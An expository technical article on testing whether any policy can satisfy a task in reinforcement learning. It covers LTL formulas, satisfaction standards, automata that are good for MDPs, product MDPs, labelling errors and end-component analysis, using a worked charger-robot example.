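# Feasibility and reachability in reinforcement learning: testing whether any policy can satisfy a task

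## What it means for a satisfying policy to exist

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, observes what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to do better on an objective that a designer has set. The objective may be a numerical reward, a task such as "deliver the parcel", or a safety rule. Feasibility is the question of whether any behaviour could meet that objective in that environment, regardless of the learning algorithm or the length of training. Reachability is the related question of whether the agent can get from its starting point to particular states, and many feasibility tests reduce to this question.

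### Models, policies and runs

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set $S$ of possible states, including the state $s_0$ where every run begins, and a set $A$ of actions for the agent to choose from. If the agent chooses $a$ in state $s$, it lands in $s'$ with probability $P(s, a, s')$. For a commuter driving across a town, the states are junctions, the actions are turns, and the probabilities cover chance events such as a level crossing having its barrier down on three mornings in ten.

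A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) uses the general definition, in which a policy maps the whole history so far to a probability for each action. Such a policy can include rules like "take the tunnel if the crossing was shut yesterday". A memoryless policy uses only the current state, as in "at the church, turn left". Whether a satisfying policy exists can depend on whether policies may use memory. Suppose a robot in a corridor between two rooms must keep visiting both. A memoryless policy that always picks the same door fails, but a policy that remembers which room the robot visited last can alternate between them.

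A run is one complete history, $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \ldots$, such as a single morning's drive, junction by junction. Runs are infinite by convention; after the commuter parks, the last state just repeats. Once the policy is fixed, chance alone decides which run occurs, so every policy comes with a probability distribution over runs. The satisfaction probability of a task $\varphi$ under a policy $\pi$ is the share of that distribution on which the task succeeds. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow formal specifications, has it as

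$$\Pr(\pi \models \varphi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[\mathbb{1}[\tau \models \varphi]\big],$$

where $\tau$ is a run and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the run satisfies $\varphi$ and 0 otherwise. If "always use the crossing" gets the commuter to work on time on seven mornings in ten, that policy has a satisfaction probability of 0.7 for the task "arrive on time". Feasibility concerns the best value over all policies, $\sup_\pi \Pr(\pi \models \varphi)$.

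### Tasks as formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a compact language for tasks of this kind, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for checking computer programs. Its basic statements are labels on states, such as *goal* or *safe*. Besides the ordinary "and", "or" and "not", it has temporal operators: X *a* means that *a* holds at the next step, G *a* that it always holds, F *a* that it holds eventually, and *a* U *b* that *a* stays true until *b* becomes true, which must happen at some point. Three short formulas cover a surprising share of practice:

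- F *goal*: reach the goal at least once.
- G *safe*: never leave the safe states.
- G F *home*: at every moment a visit home still lies ahead, so the agent returns for ever.

The order of operators matters. F G *home* means that the agent eventually gets home and stays there. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write three classic control exercises in this notation: balancing a pole on a cart is G *up*, driving an underpowered car up a hill is F *goal*, and swinging up a pendulum and holding it there is F G *up*.

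The formulas also differ in what an observer can learn from a finite recording. A recording can confirm F *goal* but never refute it, since the goal might be reached after the recording ends. The reverse holds for G *safe*, which a recording can refute but never confirm. A finite recording can neither confirm nor refute G F *home*.

### Four questions that look alike

People ask "can this task be done?" and mean at least four things.

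Some formulas fail on every run in every environment. *Fast LTL Satisfiability Checking by SAT Solvers* (2014) gives the example F *a* ∧ G ¬*a*, which requires *a* to happen eventually and also never to happen. A satisfiability checker can detect such contradictions from the formula alone, without a model of the environment. It returns either an infinite trace that satisfies the formula or an unsatisfiable core, which is a smaller part of the formula that is already contradictory. *LTLGuard* (2026) uses small language models to translate requirements into LTL, then runs such a check on the result. The core can serve as feedback for a better translation.

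No policy can satisfy an inconsistent formula in any environment, so the consistency check should come first. Later stages can miss the contradiction. *Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2024), on building programs automatically from specifications, gives a formula whose parts contradict each other because of what they imply about numbers. A synthesis game built from the purely propositional version of the formula doesn't capture this contradiction.

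A task is feasible in a given environment if some policy satisfies it there, so feasibility depends on the environment as well as the task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton*, Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2021) give a robot the formula G F *a* ∧ G F *b*, which requires it to keep visiting both region *a* and region *b*. The formula is logically consistent, but no policy can satisfy it on their map because obstacles surround region *b*. If the obstacles are removed, the same formula becomes feasible.

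A satisfying policy can exist even when a learner can't reliably find it. In an example from Yang, Littman and Carbin, an agent starts in state *g* with two actions and must eventually reach state *h*. One action leads to *h* with probability $p$, the other leads to a trap with probability $p$, and otherwise both leave the agent in *g*. A second environment swaps the two actions. In either environment, repeating the right action reaches *h* with probability one. But a learner can't tell the environments apart until it has seen a move out of *g*, and $N$ interactions produce such a move with probability at most $1-(1-p)^N$. For any fixed $N$, this bound approaches zero as $p$ does. With a thousand interactions, it is about 63% for $p = 0.001$ and about 0.1% for $p = 0.000001$.

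Checking whether a particular policy satisfies the task requires only a calculation on that policy, with no search over others. A failure shows that the policy is inadequate, not that the task is infeasible. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on an emergency-braking problem. After 50 training steps, the policy drives the car into states from which it ends up violating the constraint. After 10,000 steps, with the same car and road, the policy keeps the whole trajectory within the constraint.

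A verified policy proves that a satisfying policy exists, which in turn proves that the formula is consistent. Neither implication holds in reverse. Most bad arguments about feasibility assume that one does, usually by inferring from a policy's failure that the task is impossible.

### How certain the success must be

Whether a satisfying policy exists depends on the standard of success. The weakest standard requires a policy that satisfies the formula with probability above zero. A stronger one requires probability at least $p$. Almost-sure satisfaction requires probability exactly one, and sure satisfaction requires that every possible run satisfy the formula. *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (Doyen, Massart and Shirmohammadi, 2013) defines sure and almost-sure satisfaction, along with a "limit-sure" standard, which requires that policies exist with probabilities of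 success arbitrarily close to one.

A policy satisfies a task surely if every possible run succeeds, and almost surely if runs succeed with probability one. If you toss a fair coin until it lands heads, heads comes with probability one, but an endless sequence of tails is still possible, so success is almost sure but not sure. For a safety formula, the two are equivalent. A run that violates G *safe* does so at some finite step, and any finite sequence of steps that can occur has positive probability, so one possible violation puts the satisfaction probability below one. Doyen and colleagues report that sure, almost-sure and limit-sure satisfaction coincide for safety in MDPs, and that almost-sure and limit-sure satisfaction coincide for reaching a goal. *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (2018) extends the equivalence of almost-sure and limit-sure satisfaction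 to parity conditions, which can express every LTL formula. This means that if the best achievable satisfaction probability is one, some single policy attains it.

When a designer combines standards, being able to get arbitrarily close to probability one no longer guarantees being able to reach it. The same 2018 paper gives an MDP where policies can satisfy one condition on every run and another with probability as close to one as desired, but no policy can do so with probability exactly one. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds a similar gap for average payoff, when the designer requires a minimum on every run and a better value almost surely. Such a designer has to specify whether the second requirement must hold with probability one or only arbitrarily close to it.

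The information a test needs also depends on the standard. As Palasamudram and colleagues point out, the set of states from which almost-sure success is possible depends only on which transitions can occur, not on their exact probabilities. Whether a policy can meet a threshold such as 0.95 does depend on those probabilities. If the agent sees only part of the state, the choice of standard can determine whether a test exists. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) collects the results. For reaching a goal, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether success with positive probability is possible, and in exponential time whether almost-sure success is possible, but no algorithm can decide the threshold or limit-sure question in every case.

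### What authors mean by "feasible"

Cai and colleagues call an LTL task feasible if and only if some policy satisfies it with probability above zero. This is the weakest standard on the list. Under it, a delivery task is feasible even if the robot succeeds only once in ten thousand attempts. The definition suits their aim of finding a method that still behaves sensibly when the probability is exactly zero. They note that most existing results assume the probability is above zero.

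*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) considers a constraint $h(s) \le 0$ that must hold at every step. A policy's feasible set contains the states from which that policy keeps the constraint satisfied forever, and the paper calls the policy feasible if this set is nonempty. The largest feasible set contains every state from which at least one policy can keep the constraint satisfied forever. The paper gives the example of a fast car close to an obstacle. The car's present state is safe because it has not hit anything, but infeasible because its brakes are too weak for any policy to prevent a crash.

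A robot on an icy ledge illustrates both definitions. It crosses the ledge on its first step, slips off with probability 0.2, and is safe forever if it gets across. Under the 2021 definition, the task G *safe* is feasible because the robot stays safe with probability 0.8, which is more than zero. Yu and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics. If their definition is extended to random dynamics by requiring safety on every run, the starting state is outside the feasible set. The policy still counts as feasible because the set contains the far side of the ledge and so is not empty. Feasibility under either definition therefore doesn't guarantee that a robot starting here stays safe.

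Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also use the term "feasible policy space" for the set of policies that meet the constraint, whatever form it takes. Yang, Zheng and colleagues rightly complain that safe reinforcement learning uses "varying, often inconsistent, terminology". They distinguish an infeasible state, where no policy solves the constrained problem, from a policy that is infeasible in a state, and trace infeasibility to imperfect training and badly designed constraints. A claim of feasibility is complete only if it includes the standard the policy must meet and the starting state, as in "feasible from $s_0$ with probability at least 0.95".

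### Three kinds of requirement

Designers do not always write their requirement as a formula, and the form they choose determines which test applies.

| Requirement | Example | What the test computes |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal formula | return to the depot for ever | the best satisfaction probability, by way of an automaton with accepting states that tracks progress on the formula |
| Constraint on every state | never come within two metres of a person | the largest feasible set, often through a safety value function, and whether the start lies in it |
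| Limit on expected cost | at most 0.1 unsafe steps per episode on average | the lowest expected cost of any policy, for comparison with the limit |

The first two overlap, because requiring every state to be safe is the same as requiring the formula G *safe* to hold with probability 1. Some methods combine them. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) breaks a formula into things to reach and things to avoid, and draws on reachability methods that learn an estimate of the feasible set alongside the policy.

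Expected cost, by contrast, is an average. Yu and colleagues object that a car must keep its distance at every moment, and that a good average distance does not prevent a collision. The labels can also be confusing. Wachi and colleagues use "state constraint" for a limit on the expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states. That constraint belongs in the bottom row of the table above unless the limit is zero.

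An inequality in their survey connects limits on probability with limits on expected cost. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Suppose the best available policy enters a danger zone on one run in a hundred and then stays there for 50 steps. The probability of danger is 0.01 and the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, so with a limit of 0.1, the probability requirement is feasible but the expected cost requirement is not. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same inequality to enforce a probability limit. For episodes with steps 0 to $T$, it assigns a cost of $1-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$ to each unsafe state and $-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$ to each safe one. The undiscounted total is then the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$, so keeping its expectation at or below zero keeps the probability of danger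 at or below $\delta$. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so if a designer replaces a probability limit with a cost limit and finds the cost limit infeasible, the original requirement may still be feasible.

### Training on a task that no policy can satisfy

The simplest reward for a task is 1 if the run satisfies it and 0 otherwise. If the best satisfaction probability is zero, every policy earns zero reward, so every policy is technically optimal. The reward doesn't distinguish a policy that does nearly all of the task from one that does nothing. The learning curve stays flat at zero, as it also does for a feasible task when the learner has not yet found a success.

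In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) deliberately studied a feasible task on which training made no progress. They asked a small language model to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given tip, with ten branches of length ten. A path always exists, but four training methods, three of them meant to help when rewards are sparse, stayed at zero success. Training two of them about five times longer didn't help. Without a single correct answer, there was no gradient to learn from. When they mixed in graphs with five branches of length five, without changing the algorithm, the model learned the hard task. When they mixed in other easy graphs instead, the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. The training reward settled near 0.5, which shows that a seemingly good average can hide a task the model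 isn't learning at all.

Long plateaus can also end without a change of data. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a model on programming puzzles that it had failed in all of 128 attempts. Rewarding only full solutions produced no progress. They then warmed the model up with partial credit and switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%. Stopping at step 400 and concluding that the puzzles were impossible would have been a mistake. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves, under its modelling assumptions, that training on a mix of short and long problems should produce a long stretch of near-zero reward followed by a rapid rise when the jumps in difficulty are large.

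In these cases, learning failed on feasible tasks, and nobody could have told from the curve that the tasks were feasible. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, gives "is the task reachable?" as a first check when the solve rate stays flat even though the model receives some reward. The answer depends partly on the model being trained, because a satisfying policy can exist that a given network cannot represent or learn.

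A common way to enforce hard constraints is to attach a multiplier, an adjustable penalty weight, to each constraint and raise it for as long as the constraint is violated. Yu and colleagues show that at a starting state outside the largest feasible set, the violation never stops, so the multiplier grows without bound and the training objective diverges. They cap the multiplier at a large value. An engineer who does not know that the state is infeasible sees only an unstable run and will probably start by lowering the learning rate.

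## Turning the task into an automaton with accepting states

To check before training whether a task is feasible, a designer needs the task in a form that a program can compare with the environment. An LTL formula describes a whole infinite run, so the designer first translates it into an automaton, which has finitely many states and follows the run one step at a time, changing state as the task progresses. Some of these states are accepting, and visits to them determine whether the run satisfies the formula. One visit is enough for "reach the goal", but "keep returning to the goal" requires infinitely many.

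The designer then joins the automaton to the environment in one larger model, the product MDP, whose states record both where the agent is and how far the task has got. Whether some policy satisfies the formula becomes a question about reaching and revisiting states. The work takes five steps:

1. Choose the propositions, which are the yes-or-no facts the task depends on, and a labelling function that gives their truth values in every state.
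2. Write the task as a formula over those propositions.
3. Check that the formula is consistent.
4. Translate the formula into an automaton.
5. Build the product of the automaton and the environment.

### The charger example

A robot has to keep returning to its charger without ever falling into a pit. Its environment has five states.

| State | Label | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| i (start) | none | start | s0 with probability 0.8, pit with 0.2 |
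| s0 | none | short | c with 0.9, pit with 0.1 |
| s0 | none | long | s1 |
| s1 | none | go | c with 0.5, otherwise s1 again |
| c | *charger* | return | s0 |
| pit | *pit* | stay | pit |

The robot starts at i and has only one choice to make, at the junction s0. The short way usually gets it to the charger in one step but sometimes drops it into the pit, which it can't leave. The long way goes through s1, which may take the robot several attempts to pass but carries no risk.

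### Propositions, labels and the formula

The model has two propositions, *charger* and *pit*. The labelling function maps each state to the set of propositions that hold in it. There are four possible labels (neither, *charger* only, *pit* only, both), and the automaton needs a transition for each, even though no state in this model satisfies both propositions. The task is G F *charger* ∧ G ¬*pit*.

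*Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (Bagatella, Krause and Martius, 2024) uses a similar task, in which a farming robot must keep weeding the first and third of three fields (*a* and *c*) and never enter the second (*b*). The paper's formula is G F (*a* ∧ X F *c*) ∧ G ¬*b*. The nested part requires infinitely many visits to *a* that are each followed eventually by a visit to *c*, which is equivalent to G F *a* ∧ G F *c*. Equivalent formulas can look quite different, so it helps to write down a few runs that should pass and a few that should fail before choosing one.

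The rule that every *a* must lead to a later *b* is written G (*a* → F *b*), and the G is easy to leave out. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) lists *a* → F *b* as an example of a response task. Without the G, the formula checks *a* only at the start of the run, so it is satisfied if *a* is false then.

A satisfiability checker can then confirm that some run satisfies the formula. Checking the negation is also useful, because if it is unsatisfiable, every run satisfies the original formula and every policy will pass, which usually means the designer wrote the wrong formula. The charger formula passes both checks, since a run that alternates between c and s0 satisfies it and a run that stays in the pit does not.

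### Classes of formula

In 1987, Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli sorted LTL formulas into seven classes, partly by whether a finite recording can confirm or refute them. Yang and colleagues define the three simplest classes as follows.

- A formula is finitary if there is a fixed horizon $H$ such that the first $H$ steps settle the verdict. An example is *a* ∧ X *a*, which says that *a* holds for the first two steps.
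- A formula is a guarantee if every satisfying run has a finite beginning that already proves success. An example is F *a*.
- A formula is a safety formula if every violating run has a finite beginning that already proves failure. An example is G *a*.

The finitary formulas are exactly those that are both guarantee and safety formulas. "Reach the charger within three steps" is finitary, because after three steps the robot has either succeeded or failed. Without the deadline, it is only a guarantee formula.

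The remaining four classes are larger. Obligation formulas combine guarantee and safety conditions, as in F *goal* ∧ G ¬*pit*. Recurrence formulas require something to happen infinitely often, as in G F *a*, and persistence formulas require something to eventually become true and stay true, as in F G *a*. Reactivity formulas combine recurrence and persistence conditions, and this class contains every LTL formula. The charger task is a recurrence formula because the recurrence class includes all safety formulas, and joining two recurrence formulas with "and" gives another recurrence formula.

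### From formula to automaton

One way to build the automaton is to let each state represent the part of the task that remains. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) defines a function "after" that takes a formula and the label of one step, and returns the formula that the rest of the run must satisfy. For example, if the formula is *a* ∨ (*b* U *c*) and *a* or *c* holds at the first step, the result is "true" and nothing remains to be done. If only *b* holds, the result is *b* U *c*. If none holds, the result is "false", and no continuation can satisfy the formula.

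Applied to F *charger*, the function gives only two results, F *charger* itself and "true". Applied to G ¬*pit*, it gives G ¬*pit* and "false". To turn F *charger* into G F *charger*, the automaton starts waiting again after each success. Together these pieces give an automaton with three states:

- q0, where it starts: no pit so far, and no charger at the latest step.
- q1, accepting: no pit so far, and the robot is at the charger.
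- q2, a sink: the robot has been in the pit.

From q0 or q1, a label containing *pit* leads to q2, a label with *charger* but not *pit* leads to q1, and an empty label leads to q0. No label leads out of q2. A run satisfies the task if and only if it visits q1 infinitely often. Some authors mark transitions as accepting instead of states. Two states are then enough, because the transition taken on seeing the charger can be accepting.

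The method of remaining formulas works directly only for some kinds of formula. Esparza and colleagues show how it fails on F G ((*a* U *b*) ∨ *c*). The resulting automaton accepts a run where *a* holds forever and *b* and *c* never do, although *a* U *b* is never true on that run. The automaton can check that *a* holds in the meantime, but not that *b* eventually holds. An automaton built by hand this way could make an impossible task look feasible, so a translation tool is safer for anything more complicated than the charger task.

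### Which automaton to use

| Automaton | It accepts a run if | Where it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | the run reaches an accepting state once | finitary and guarantee formulas |
| Deterministic Büchi | the run visits an accepting state infinitely often | recurrence formulas and the smaller classes |
| Deterministic Rabin | for at least one pair of sets (*I*, *F*), the run visits *I* infinitely often and *F* only finitely often | all of LTL, when the tester has or estimates a model |
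| Limit-deterministic Büchi | the run visits an accepting state infinitely often, after entering a part of the automaton without choices | all of LTL, especially for learning |
| Nondeterministic Büchi | at least one sequence of choices visits an accepting state infinitely often | checks on the formula alone |

In a deterministic automaton, each label allows exactly one move from each state. A finite automaton also works for safety formulas, but every state is accepting except one rejecting sink, and a run fails if it reaches that sink.

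A deterministic Büchi automaton can't express F G *home*. Suppose one could. If the robot stays home from the start, the formula is true, so the automaton must eventually visit an accepting state. If the robot then leaves for one step and stays home from then on, the formula is still true, so the automaton must visit an accepting state again. The robot can keep leaving for one step after each such visit, for ever. That run violates the formula because the robot leaves home infinitely often, but the automaton accepts it because it visits accepting states infinitely often.

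A Rabin automaton handles F G *home* with two states, "home" and "away", and accepts a run that visits "home" infinitely often and "away" only finitely often. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) starts in a waiting state, where it can remain whatever the agent does. The agent chooses when to jump to an accepting state, which amounts to guessing that it will stay home from then on. After the jump, a single step away from home sends the automaton to a sink.

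Either type of automaton works for a test on a known model, but the difference matters more in learning. A designer can turn a Büchi condition into a reward for visiting accepting states, but Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019) note in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* that more complex conditions such as parity have no natural translation into rewards. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) use Rabin automata in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* because their algorithm first estimates the transition probabilities. They cite a 2022 result that Rabin automata are unsuitable for methods that learn without a model.

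LDBAs and Rabin automata have similarly bad worst cases, so worst-case size is a weak reason for choosing between them. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Hau and Abate (2026) prefer LDBAs partly because the number of states in a Rabin automaton can grow like $2^{2^n}$, where $n$ is the length of the formula. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) gives a double-exponential lower bound for LDBAs too. Rabin automata can also grow in their number of pairs. The construction in *A Direct Translation from LTL with Past to Deterministic Rabin Automata* (2024) may need up to $2^n$ pairs, where $n$ now counts the propositions and future operators in the formula. LDBAs do have an advantage in practice. Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025), in *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic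 LTL Planning*, call the practical difference "enormous" and say that all state-of-the-art tools now avoid full determinism.

### Why the automaton must not need to see the future

Nondeterministic Büchi automata have the advantage of being only singly exponential in size in the worst case. However, they accept a run if some sequence of choices works, even if finding that sequence requires knowledge of the future that an agent in a random environment doesn't have.

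Hahn and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin that produces an endless sequence of *a*'s and *b*'s. Before each toss, their automaton has to commit to which letter will come next. If the commitment is wrong, the automaton has no move and the run fails. The automaton accepts every sequence, because for any sequence known in advance, some series of commitments gets every letter right. The true satisfaction probability is therefore 1. In the product of the automaton and the coin, however, the policy has to make each commitment before the toss. Any policy gets $n$ tosses right with probability $(1/2)^n$, which is about one in a million for 20 tosses, and gets every toss right with probability 0. A feasibility test on this product would report that no policy can satisfy the task, even though every sequence of tosses satisfies it.

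The error can also be partial and therefore harder to notice. Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova (2022), in *On Good-for-MDPs Automata*, describe a process that produces an *a* and then either *a* forever or *b* forever. Their automaton accepts both outcomes but has to choose between them while reading the first letter. The true probability is again 1, but the product gives 2/3, because the best choice is the more likely outcome, which has probability 2/3. A designer who requires a probability of 0.95 would therefore reject the task.

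An automaton is good for MDPs if this loss never occurs. For an automaton $\mathcal{A}$ and a finite MDP $M$, let $\mathrm{PSem}$ be the best probability, over all policies, that the labels of the run form a sequence that $\mathcal{A}$ accepts. Let $\mathrm{PSyn}$ be the best probability of an accepting run in the product, where the policy also makes the automaton's choices as it goes along. Then

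$$\mathrm{PSyn}(M,\mathcal{A}) \le \mathrm{PSem}(M,\mathcal{A}),$$

and $\mathcal{A}$ is good for MDPs if the two are equal for every finite $M$. The inequality has a useful consequence. If the automaton expresses the right formula but isn't good for MDPs, the product can only underestimate. A positive answer still proves that a satisfying policy exists, and only the negative answers are suspect.

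Every deterministic automaton is good for MDPs because it has no choices to resolve. The usual LDBA constructions are too, as the jump for F G *home* shows. In a finite MDP, a run almost surely ends up circulating in some fixed set of states, called an end component. Once a policy has brought the agent into such a set and will keep it there, the present state determines whether the set lies entirely at home, and if it does, the policy can jump. In the coin example, no such moment comes, because every toss is as uncertain as the last.

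Schewe and colleagues give an exponential-time algorithm for deciding whether a given automaton has the property, a problem that is PSPACE-hard. In practice, using a construction proven to guarantee the property is easier. Trying an unproven automaton on a few examples gives poor evidence that it has the property, because Hahn and colleagues found that many automata built from random formulas have it anyway.

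An automaton that is good for MDPs can still make learning difficult. An LDBA may offer many possible jumps, and an agent can't undo a wrong one. Hahn and colleagues therefore propose "slim" automata, which offer at most two moves for the same label. They report that automata that left less room for irreversible mistakes helped learning in their experiments.

### The product

The product of an MDP with states $S$ and a deterministic automaton with states $Q$ has a state $(s,q)$ for every pair. Its transitions are

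$$P^\times\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big) = \begin{cases} P(s,a,s') & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $L(s')$ is the label of the new environment state and $\delta$ gives the automaton's next state. In words, the environment moves with its usual probabilities and the automaton follows. If the automaton is an LDBA, each jump becomes an extra action that changes $q$ with probability one and leaves $s$ where it is.

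In the charger example there are $5 \times 3 = 15$ pairs. The robot starts at i, whose label is empty, so the first product state is (i, q0). From there it can reach (s0, q0) and (pit, q2), then (s1, q0) and (c, q1), and from (c, q1) it returns to (s0, q0). These five are the only reachable states. A pair like (c, q0) can't occur, because arriving at the charger always moves the automaton to q1 or, after a fall, leaves it in q2. The only reachable accepting state is (c, q1), so the task is now to visit (c, q1) infinitely often.

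Each environment state occurs here with only one automaton state, so the robot needs no memory. The robot that must keep visiting two rooms does need memory, and the product supplies it. The product contains the corridor more than once, with different automaton states for "first room next" and "second room next", so a policy can choose a different door in each. A policy that depends only on the current product state therefore has finite memory in the original environment. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) states that such policies are enough to reach the maximum satisfaction probability.

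Papers differ on which label the automaton reads. Voloshin and colleagues use the label of the state the agent enters, as above. Perez and colleagues use the label of the state it leaves, so the automaton runs one step behind. In the charger example, that version has seven reachable states, because the robot is in (c, q0) when it arrives at the charger and in (s0, q1) one step later, and it passes through (pit, q0) before (pit, q2). Both versions give the same satisfaction probability, but tools that use different versions will generally report different numbers of reachable states.

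A more serious discrepancy is whether the automaton reads the label of the starting state. Voloshin and colleagues have it read that label first. In the definitions of Bagatella and colleagues and of Hau and Abate, the automaton begins in its initial state and the first label it reads is that of the second environment state. Skipping the starting label makes no difference for the charger robot, since i has an empty label and the task is about the long run. But it shifts the task *a* ∧ X *a* by one step, and for G ¬*pit* it would miss the violation when a robot starts in a pit and climbs out.

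Perez and colleagues point out that one can sample a run of the environment and update the automaton's state alongside it, instead of constructing all the pairs in advance. This also works when the probabilities are unknown. Hau and Abate do the same, and save computation by stopping a simulated run, with value 0, once the automaton enters a component from which it can no longer accept. They define such a component as a largest possible set of mutually reachable states that lacks some of the required accepting states. The definition also needs the condition that nothing leads out of the set. Without it, the waiting state of the F G *home* automaton would count as a dead end, even though an accepting state is one jump away.

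### Wrong labels

Yang and colleagues describe the labelling function as a classifier from states to truth values, and like any classifier it can be wrong. In the charger example, a single labelling mistake can make a feasible task appear infeasible, or the reverse.

If c lacks its *charger* label, the automaton never reaches q1 and the test reports probability 0. If s1 is mislabeled *pit*, the long way leads to the sink, even though it is harmless. Only the short way remains, and the robot survives its start and $n$ trips with probability $0.8 \times 0.9^n$. This tends to 0 as $n$ grows, so the test again reports 0. If the pit is labeled *charger* instead of *pit*, every run eventually passes and the test reports 1. Removing the pit's label changes nothing, because a robot stuck in the pit can never return to the charger, but it would matter if the robot could climb out.

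Most of these mistakes show up in a list of the environment states that occur with each automaton state. If an accepting state is missing from the list, or the sink occurs with a state that should be harmless, the labels need rechecking before anyone declares the task infeasible. An answer of exactly 1 in an environment with obvious dangers is equally suspicious.

Labels from a camera or another learned detector are wrong only some of the time, and the effect of these errors depends on the class of the formula. Suppose the detector reports a nonexistent pit on one step in a hundred, independently each time. A single false alarm permanently violates G ¬*pit*, so even a robot that avoids every pit gets through 1,000 steps without a recorded violation with probability only $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. Under G F *charger*, occasional failures to notice the charger do no harm, since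 there will be other visits. But if the detector keeps reporting a nonexistent charger now and then, forever, a robot that never charges will be counted as satisfying the formula.

### Missing propositions

If a proposition is missing, the test still runs normally, but its plausible result applies to a different task. For example, if the task is to use two chargers but both carry the same label, the closest formula is G F *charger*, which a robot can satisfy by always using the same one. In the farm example from Bagatella and colleagues, a designer who left out *b* could not distinguish a path through the forbidden second field from a path over bare ground.

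The designer can detect a missing proposition by writing out the labels, step by step, for pairs of runs they would judge differently. If both runs in a pair give the same sequence of labels, no formula over the current propositions can separate them. Sometimes the state must be extended before a proposition can be added, because a labelling function can use only what the state contains. For example, "never let the battery fall below 10%" requires the state to include the battery level.

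### Growth of the automaton

Weinhuber and colleagues measured how the number of automaton states grows with $n$ for the formulas G F (*a* ∧ X$^n$ *b*), which require that, infinitely often, *a* holds and *b* holds exactly $n$ steps later. The translation tool Owl produced 256 states for $n = 8$, and 1,024 states remained for $n = 10$ even after their general reduction method. A deterministic automaton has to track whether *a* held at each of the last $n$ steps, and there are $2^n$ possible combinations.

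Their direct construction needs 9 states for $n = 8$ and 11 for $n = 10$. The policy picks one *a* at a time to follow, and the automaton counts $n$ steps, checks for *b*, and returns to the start. The policy may also abandon a count at any step and start again. Picking the wrong *a* only delays success, because if the pattern recurs forever there is always another chance, and even random picks succeed infinitely often with probability one. This automaton is nondeterministic but good for MDPs, unlike the one for the coin, where a single mistake ended the run.

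For formulas outside this family, the general reduction often but not always makes the automaton smaller. On a protocol formula that requires an acknowledgement to arrive within 8 steps of being sent, it cut Owl's automaton from 261 states to 21 in 0.14 seconds. On a formula with nested "until" operators, it cut the automaton from 433 states to 249 and took nearly 28 seconds. In one family, the number of states rose by one because the reduced automaton includes a sink that Owl leaves implicit.

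Excessive growth is easy to notice because the translation runs out of time or the product is far larger than the environment. The product can have as many states as the environment's number of states times the automaton's. With 10,000 environment states, an automaton with 256 states gives up to 2.56 million pairs, and one with 9 states gives up to 90,000. Long exact delays often cause this growth, and a designer who can accept a coarser clock may shorten them. Using ten-second steps instead of one-second steps reduces a delay of 60 steps to 6, so a deterministic automaton for the pattern above needs to remember 64 combinations instead of about $10^{18}$.

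## Testing for a satisfying policy when the model is known

A designer who has built the product MDP and knows its transition probabilities can settle feasibility by calculation, without training an agent. The calculation has five steps:

1. Find the maximal end components, the largest parts of the product in which a policy can stay forever and keep visiting every state.
2. Keep the ones in which the run can meet the automaton's acceptance condition forever.
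3. Find the states from which the agent can reach an accepting component with any probability above zero.
4. Among those, find the states from which it can do so with probability one.
5. For the states in between, compute the best probability of getting there.

The first four steps use only the product's graph, which shows the states each action can lead to. The third step gives the answer if the designer requires only a positive probability, and the fourth gives it if the designer requires probability one. A threshold such as 0.9 may also require the fifth step.

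### Finding the accepting end components

*INTERLEAVE* (Bansal and Singh, 2025) defines an end component as a set of states, together with some of their actions, in which an agent using only those actions can get from any state to any other and has zero probability of leaving the set. An action with a one-in-ten chance of leaving is excluded because an agent that repeats it forever will almost surely leave. An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it, and each state belongs to at most one maximal end component.

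Inside an end component, a policy that picks at random among the component's actions visits every state in the component infinitely often with probability one. With a Büchi automaton, an end component is therefore accepting exactly when it contains an accepting state. Since every run almost surely ends up in some end component, the maximum probability of satisfying the task equals the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component.

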